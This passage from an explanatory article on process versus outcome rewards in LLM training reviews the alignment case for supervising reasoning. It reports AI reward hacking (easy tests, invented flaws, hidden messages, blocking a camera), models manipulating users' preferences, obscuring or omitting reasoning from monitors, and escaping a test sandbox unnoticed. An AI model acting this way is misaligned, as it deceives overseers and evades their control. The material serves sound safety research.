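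*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing imperfect step scores amplifies their errors and lets a policy gain reward from steps that the PRM overrates. One fix, called PURE, uses the lowest score among the current and future steps instead of the sum. Ten restatements then add no reward, because adding a step can't raise a minimum.

Another fix is to keep retraining the scorer. PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), takes its step rewards from the log-probability ratio described earlier. The scorer is trained as an ORM but used as a PRM, so it can learn from the policy's newest solutions using only an answer check. The policy receives these step rewards along with the usual reward for a correct answer. Extra step labels may add little to such a scorer, since adding the Math-Shepherd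 labels brought no improvement in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME improved on the finetuned starting model by an average of 15.1%, but that gain includes whatever training with the answer check alone would have achieved.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues provide the missing comparison and introduce a method called conditional reward modelling. Their scorer estimates the probability, h, that a step ruins a solution that was still on course. The step's reward is log(1 − h), which is never above zero, so padding a solution with extra steps can't increase the total reward. If three steps have h values of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1, their rewards are about −0.02, −0.69 and −0.11. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of a right answer, which is 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.44.

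The same 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with several rewards and tested on six sets of maths problems. The last column is the unweighted average of the six results.

| Reward in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 76.2% | 30.0% | 43.7% |
| Standard PRM only | 71.6% | 10.0% | 36.9% |
| PURE only | 76.0% | 26.6% | 42.2% |
| Conditional reward only | 77.8% | 43.3% | 48.5% |
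| PRIME, which includes the answer check | 81.2% | 26.6% | 44.5% |
| PURE and answer check | 82.4% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Conditional reward and answer check | 80.4% | 33.3% | 49.7% |

The standard PRM did clearly worse than the answer check, which supports DeepSeek's decision. All three methods that combined step rewards with the answer check beat the check alone on average, with leads of four to six percentage points on MATH-500, though PRIME's average lead was under one point. The AIME results are noisy because the test has only 30 problems, so the ten-point drop when the answer check was added to the conditional reward amounts to three problems.

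The conditional reward depends more on answer keys than the table suggests. Its scorer was trained on the Math-Shepherd data, whose labels came from checking completions against known answers. It also counts a step as bad only if the solution can no longer reach the right answer afterward, so the face-mask step might not count. The results in the table are all shares of right answers, so they show that process rewards can help a policy solve more problems, but not that these rewards lower the policy's trace error.

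Finding wrong steps still seems to depend on step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a scorer that estimates after each step whether the reasoning so far is valid, and flags the first step where the estimate drops below 0.5. On ProcessBench, the scorer did 9.2% better than a supervised PRM trained under the same conditions. It also beat the Qwen team's PRM on the MATH problems, but the Qwen PRM, which had much more step supervision, was the best overall. A PRM trained on automatically guessed step labels scored very low.

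### Proofs

When a problem asks for a proof that a statement is true, there is no final answer to match, because the conclusion is given and only the steps can be right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore returned to a learned scorer.

Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fatally flawed.

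Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier learned by reinforcement learning to match their scores. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it invented the flaws it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added another grader, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The average quality rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the grader that produced these ratings was the same one the verifier had trained against.

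The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof, and it earned a higher reward for reporting a flaw than for denying it. As the policy improved, the team retrained the verifier on new proofs. In the last two rounds, repeated grading and cross-checking replaced human labels entirely. DeepSeek had cited this resource-intensive retraining as a reason to avoid learned rewards, but checking a final answer was not an alternative for proofs.

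The policy solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final results, so the policy could not have achieved them by exploiting errors in its own verifier. These results took a great deal of computation, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 assessments of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

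The verifier combines features of ORMs and PRMs. It gives one score per proof, as an ORM does, but the score depends on whether the steps are sound. The whole-solution labels from OpenAI's large PRM also depended on the soundness of the steps.

A formal proof checker can verify every step of a proof without a learned scorer. The policy writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The reward is a single pass or fail at the end, which makes it outcome supervision, yet a pass certifies every step. The claim "there are 2 days in a day" would fail because it has no valid proof. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant. A pass also covers only the finished proof, not the reasoning trace the model wrote while looking for it.

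## The alignment argument for supervising the process

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at several organisations gave two arguments that process supervision would make AI systems safer as well as more accurate. The first, the understanding argument, is that training on approved steps produces reasoning people can follow. This argument has weakened as models have learned to solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. The second, the tampering argument, is that a system won't learn to fool its judge if the judge evaluates each action before it takes effect. This argument has some experimental support, but it depends on a feature of training that many step-reward methods lack.

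### The case in 2022 and 2023

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written at Ought, an organisation working on AI tools for reviewing scientific literature. They started from tasks whose outcomes nobody can measure in time to train a model, such as thirty-year forecasts. People already rely on the process for some such tasks. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Outcome supervision favours tasks with fast feedback, such as holding people's attention, over policy and long-range planning. Process supervision would break a long task into short steps that a person could demonstrate or judge.

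Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that capable systems would game whatever outcome developers measured. If corrupting an institution or compromising a sensor is the easiest way to a high score, a system under enough pressure to score highly will eventually do it. They compare training a business adviser by rewarding decisions that later produce good returns with rewarding decisions that look good to a supervisor before the results are known. The supervisor has AI tools to help evaluate the decisions.

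They doubted that process supervision would win by default. Training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure, and systems trained this way had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

Uesato and colleagues added that process supervision both requires and encourages human understanding. This requirement can be expensive because it may call for experts. For example, a program can optimise a chip layout for power use and area without feedback on its individual choices, but giving that feedback would take an expert in chip design. They recommended outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for other tasks.

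Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also claimed a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance lost by choosing a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method also performs better. They cautioned that nobody knew whether this result would hold outside mathematics. The result also came from choosing among finished solutions, not from training a policy.

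Anthropic made the broadest claim in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, which said that process-oriented learning might be the simplest way to reduce many problems with advanced AI. Experts would continue to understand the steps because the AI would have to justify a step to be rewarded for it. People could also give negative feedback as soon as a step showed signs of deception or the pursuit of resources. Anthropic thought the approach might work "up to and somewhat beyond human-level capabilities", and wanted to study its limits and the effects of mixing process and outcome feedback.

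### Judging an action before its consequences

Unlike the understanding argument, which is about what the steps look like, the tampering argument is about which consequences can affect the reward. It can hold even if nobody sees how the system chose its action.

Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to maximise its users' total satisfaction. It could do so by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the assistant suggests an article every day for ten days and the user rates each one out of 10. Useful articles earn a 7 every day, for a total of 70. A sensational article on the first day earns only a 5, but it shifts the user's taste so that easy suggestions earn a 9 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 86. Training on the total therefore favours the sensational article.

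Now suppose that each suggestion is rewarded only with its own rating. On the first day, the useful article earns 7 and the sensational one earns 5, so training favours the useful one. The later 9s reward only the later suggestions. Uesato and colleagues point out that the assistant can still change its users. If the sensational article had earned an 8, training would have favoured it and the user's taste would still have shifted, although the shift would not have been the reason training favoured it.

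Rating every step gives this protection only if the algorithm doesn't credit a step with later ratings. Reinforcement learning usually credits an action with the rewards that follow it, and if the algorithm adds the later ratings to the first day's, the comparison is again 86 against 70. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by treating each step as a separate episode when they trained a policy with their PRM. PURE doesn't avoid it, because a step's reward there depends on later scores.

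Their experiments still couldn't test the tampering argument, because a step in a maths solution changes nothing outside the solution. The policy has no user to influence or sensor to block.

Developers could instead keep outcome rewards and penalise tampering whenever someone notices it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering people can detect, and it is hard to measure whether an assistant has changed what its users want. A developer could end up fixing the obvious cases and leaving the subtle ones.

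### The MONA experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the tampering argument into a training method in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic because no action gets credit for what happens after it, but the overseer considers where an action is likely to lead when approving it. An overseer who expects an action to help next month can reward it today, so the system can still learn long-term plans, provided the overseer understands how each action helps.

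"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, based on test-driven development, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If the reward for passing the tests also counts towards writing them, the model gets more reward by making the tests too easy. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of their quality. In the second environment, a model handles loan applications in two steps and could pass information from the first step to the second in a form the overseer can't read. The third is a gridworld, a simple simulated grid in which an agent pushes boxes and can block the camera meant to watch it.

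Ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step reward hacking, and MONA prevented it without the overseer having to detect the hack. This is good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence that the method would be competitive on real work, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the gridworld was a toy environment.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, first took process supervision to promise that people would understand what the AI is doing. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), he imagines an AI developing cheaper car sensors. It repeatedly thinks, prints a proposed next step, and carries it out. People can read the printouts but not the thinking between them, during which the AI might plan an escape. The printed step might itself be part of that plan. Byrnes objected that calling this "process-based" confuses a plan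 for training with a hope about what the training will produce.

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted the idea in his writing on aligning advanced AI, replied that the proposal didn't depend on seeing the thinking. By Byrnes's account, Karnofsky would accept five hours of hidden brainstorming if the AI had no contact with the outside world during that time and training never passed credit back through a period in which its actions took effect. This reply relies only on the tampering argument, not the understanding argument. Byrnes agreed that the proposal solves the problem it addresses, which is training that gradually rewards a system for gaining power in the world.

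The system would still learn to make proposals look better than they are. Karnofsky answered that this habit is not the kind that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agreed.

Byrnes and Karnofsky disagreed more about goals that generalise badly. An auditor cares about the future, so a system needs expectations about the future to predict what the auditor will approve. Byrnes expected that a capable system would also come to have preferences about the future. These preferences would usually help it win approval in training, so training would reinforce them. They would cause trouble only in an unfamiliar situation where the system could do something irreversible before anyone corrected it. Karnofsky was more hopeful that removing the reward for seeking power would be substantial progress, and perhaps enough. Karnofsky also suggested that systems might learn the wrong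 goal less often under process supervision than under outcome supervision. Byrnes replied that this would show only that outcome supervision is worse.

Much of this argument depends on how advanced AI will work. Byrnes assumes a system that plans using its own learned model of the world and improves mainly by reinforcement learning. He warns that readers who expect something closer to a language-model agent may reach different conclusions.

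The objection about capability depends less on that assumption. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. An auditor can check that the question is reasonable. But to train the system well, the auditor would have to recognise it as the one useful proposal among a thousand that look equally reasonable, which may require redoing much of the project. Process supervision would also rule out good actions that people can't explain in advance. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo's move 37, which was effective although human Go experts would have called it a mistake.

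DeepSeek-R1's success with answer checks supports Byrnes's argument that giving up outcome rewards reduces capability, at least for mathematics and code. Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, partly answers this by arguing that the choice matters for long tasks whose success is hard to define, and that outcome rewards were never a concern for short tasks with checkable results. Stuhlmüller and Byun had those long tasks in mind, and outcome data for them are scarce. An auditor is also most likely to lack context on such tasks, so the disagreement is about whether someone can judge a step well without redoing the work behind it.

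### Why many researchers now leave the trace alone

By 2025, the most prominent safety advice about reasoning traces was nearly the opposite of the 2023 advice. Researchers from several organisations jointly urged developers to preserve monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a trace. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term more broadly, to include evidence from a system's actions and outputs.

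Outcome rewards worked better than many people had expected, and they had not yet produced the unreadable reasoning that supporters of process supervision feared. They led to plenty of reward hacking, but models often described it openly in their reasoning traces. Ungraded traces were therefore useful evidence, and grading them risked making them less reliable. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that penalising a model for bad thoughts can hide the thoughts without stopping the behaviour.

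Opinion may have moved less than it seems. When one researcher described process supervision as the former consensus among safety researchers, Shah disagreed, recalling perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands of employees, who favoured it for safety reasons. Shah said many people at OpenAI preferred outcome rewards on safety grounds, because they wanted to keep training pressure off the trace. Another participant also recalled that some safety researchers had tried to hold the line but most hadn't. These are recollections, and Anthropic's statement shows that at least one company publicly endorsed process supervision. Still, some researchers already worried about grading traces at the time.

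Some researchers hold that either kind of feedback is fairly safe alone and that the danger comes from combining them. A model trained only on process feedback has little reason to reach a result by means it can't show, and a model trained only on outcome feedback has little reason to disguise its reasoning. A model trained on both may earn more reward by doing one thing and writing another. If this is right, the danger applies to PRIME and other methods that combine step rewards with an answer check.

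### When a reward on the trace does harm

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, predict that mixing output and trace rewards is harmful only in some cases. They split the reward into a part that depends on the final output, which shapes the computation a model performs, and a part that depends on the text of the trace, which shapes the words it writes. They predict harm when the words that earn the trace reward cannot truthfully describe the computation that earns the output reward.

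A reward on the reasoning trace conflicts with the reward on the outcome if the model can't earn both while describing its computation in the trace. Training then pushes the trace away from the computation. In one experiment, a model had to track a series of coin flips while a length penalty pushed it to abbreviate, and its abbreviations became so terse that a monitor could no longer tell what the model was working out. By contrast, a reward for writing entirely in capital letters makes the trace unpleasant to read, but the model can still describe everything it does. Kaufmann and colleagues call such rewards orthogonal.

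Rewards are aligned when earning the reward for the reasoning trace also helps the model earn the reward for its output. Process supervision that penalises flawed steps and rewards sound derivations is one example, since sound steps tend to lead to right answers.

The predictions were tested on the coin-flip task and on a coding task in which a monitor looked for signs that the model was planning to insert a backdoor. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments on grading traces showed no damage to monitorability.

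Neither task involved grading mathematical steps, so the reassurance about PRMs is a prediction, though a plausible one if the PRM is accurate. In the face-mask problem, for example, a policy can earn both rewards by writing a sound second step. An inaccurate PRM could still create a conflict. If it gives low scores to a valid but unfamiliar method that produces more right answers, the policy can earn more reward by using that method but writing something more conventional. Conflicts should be more common outside mathematics, where manipulation can raise an outcome measure but a judge would give any honest account of it a low score.

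### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Kaufmann and colleagues focus on tasks where the important computation happens in the written trace. Uesato and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a trace need not represent a model's reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. On hard problems, models needed the written steps to succeed, which was the practical protection against this mismatch.

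That protection is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on tests of models before their release. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes.

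A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps a model writes down. If the model can solve a problem that takes a person 40 minutes without writing anything, its written steps may be an explanation produced for the PRM, and rewarding them may improve the explanation without changing how the model finds the answer. Many of the problems in the early PRM experiments would take a strong student well under 40 minutes. The ability to solve such problems without text doesn't prove that models write misleading steps in practice, but it makes a correct written solution weaker evidence of how the model reached the answer.

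Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When AISI asked models to leave out specified content, recent models succeeded more often than older ones, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models had explicit instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often they would do this unprompted.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that models will continue to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing out their steps, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they do write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies. A more capable monitor can help with reasoning traces that are difficult to interpret, but not with steps that the model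 left out.

This is less of a problem for the tampering argument because it allows hidden thinking. But its judge then has to rely on the proposed actions, and some of AISI's results are discouraging there too. AISI told models to try to escape from its weakest simulated sandbox, an isolated test environment, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of all runs, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

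### Whether rollout labels inherit the argument

Most of the automatic step rewards described earlier come from final answers, and no person endorsed the steps. A step that no human can follow still gets a high rollout label if it helps the completer reach the correct answer, so the argument that process supervision rewards reasoning humans understand doesn't apply to these rewards.

The tampering argument applies less well to rollout labels, because it requires a judgement made before the consequences occur, and a rollout label comes from simulating those consequences. In the reading assistant example, a completer would simulate the remaining nine days many times and record the total satisfaction. The sensational article would get the better label, 86 against 70. This looks like process supervision because the label is assigned to the first step, but it rewards the change in the user's taste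 just as training on the total does.

In mathematics this does little harm, because no reasoning step can alter the answer key. The risk arises if developers use the method for tasks in which an agent can influence the person or system that measures its success. The log-probability rewards in PRIME and the conditional rewards of Zhang, Shan and colleagues have the same weakness because their scorers also learn from outcomes.

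Asking a language model to judge each step is closer to the original idea. The model can judge a step without seeing what follows, so the tampering argument can apply if training also gives the step no credit for later rewards. The understanding argument then depends on how closely the model's judgements match those of people. Both arguments apply most strongly to human step labels such as those in PRM800K, but only to the labels themselves, because the policy trains against a PRM that imitates the labellers imperfectly.
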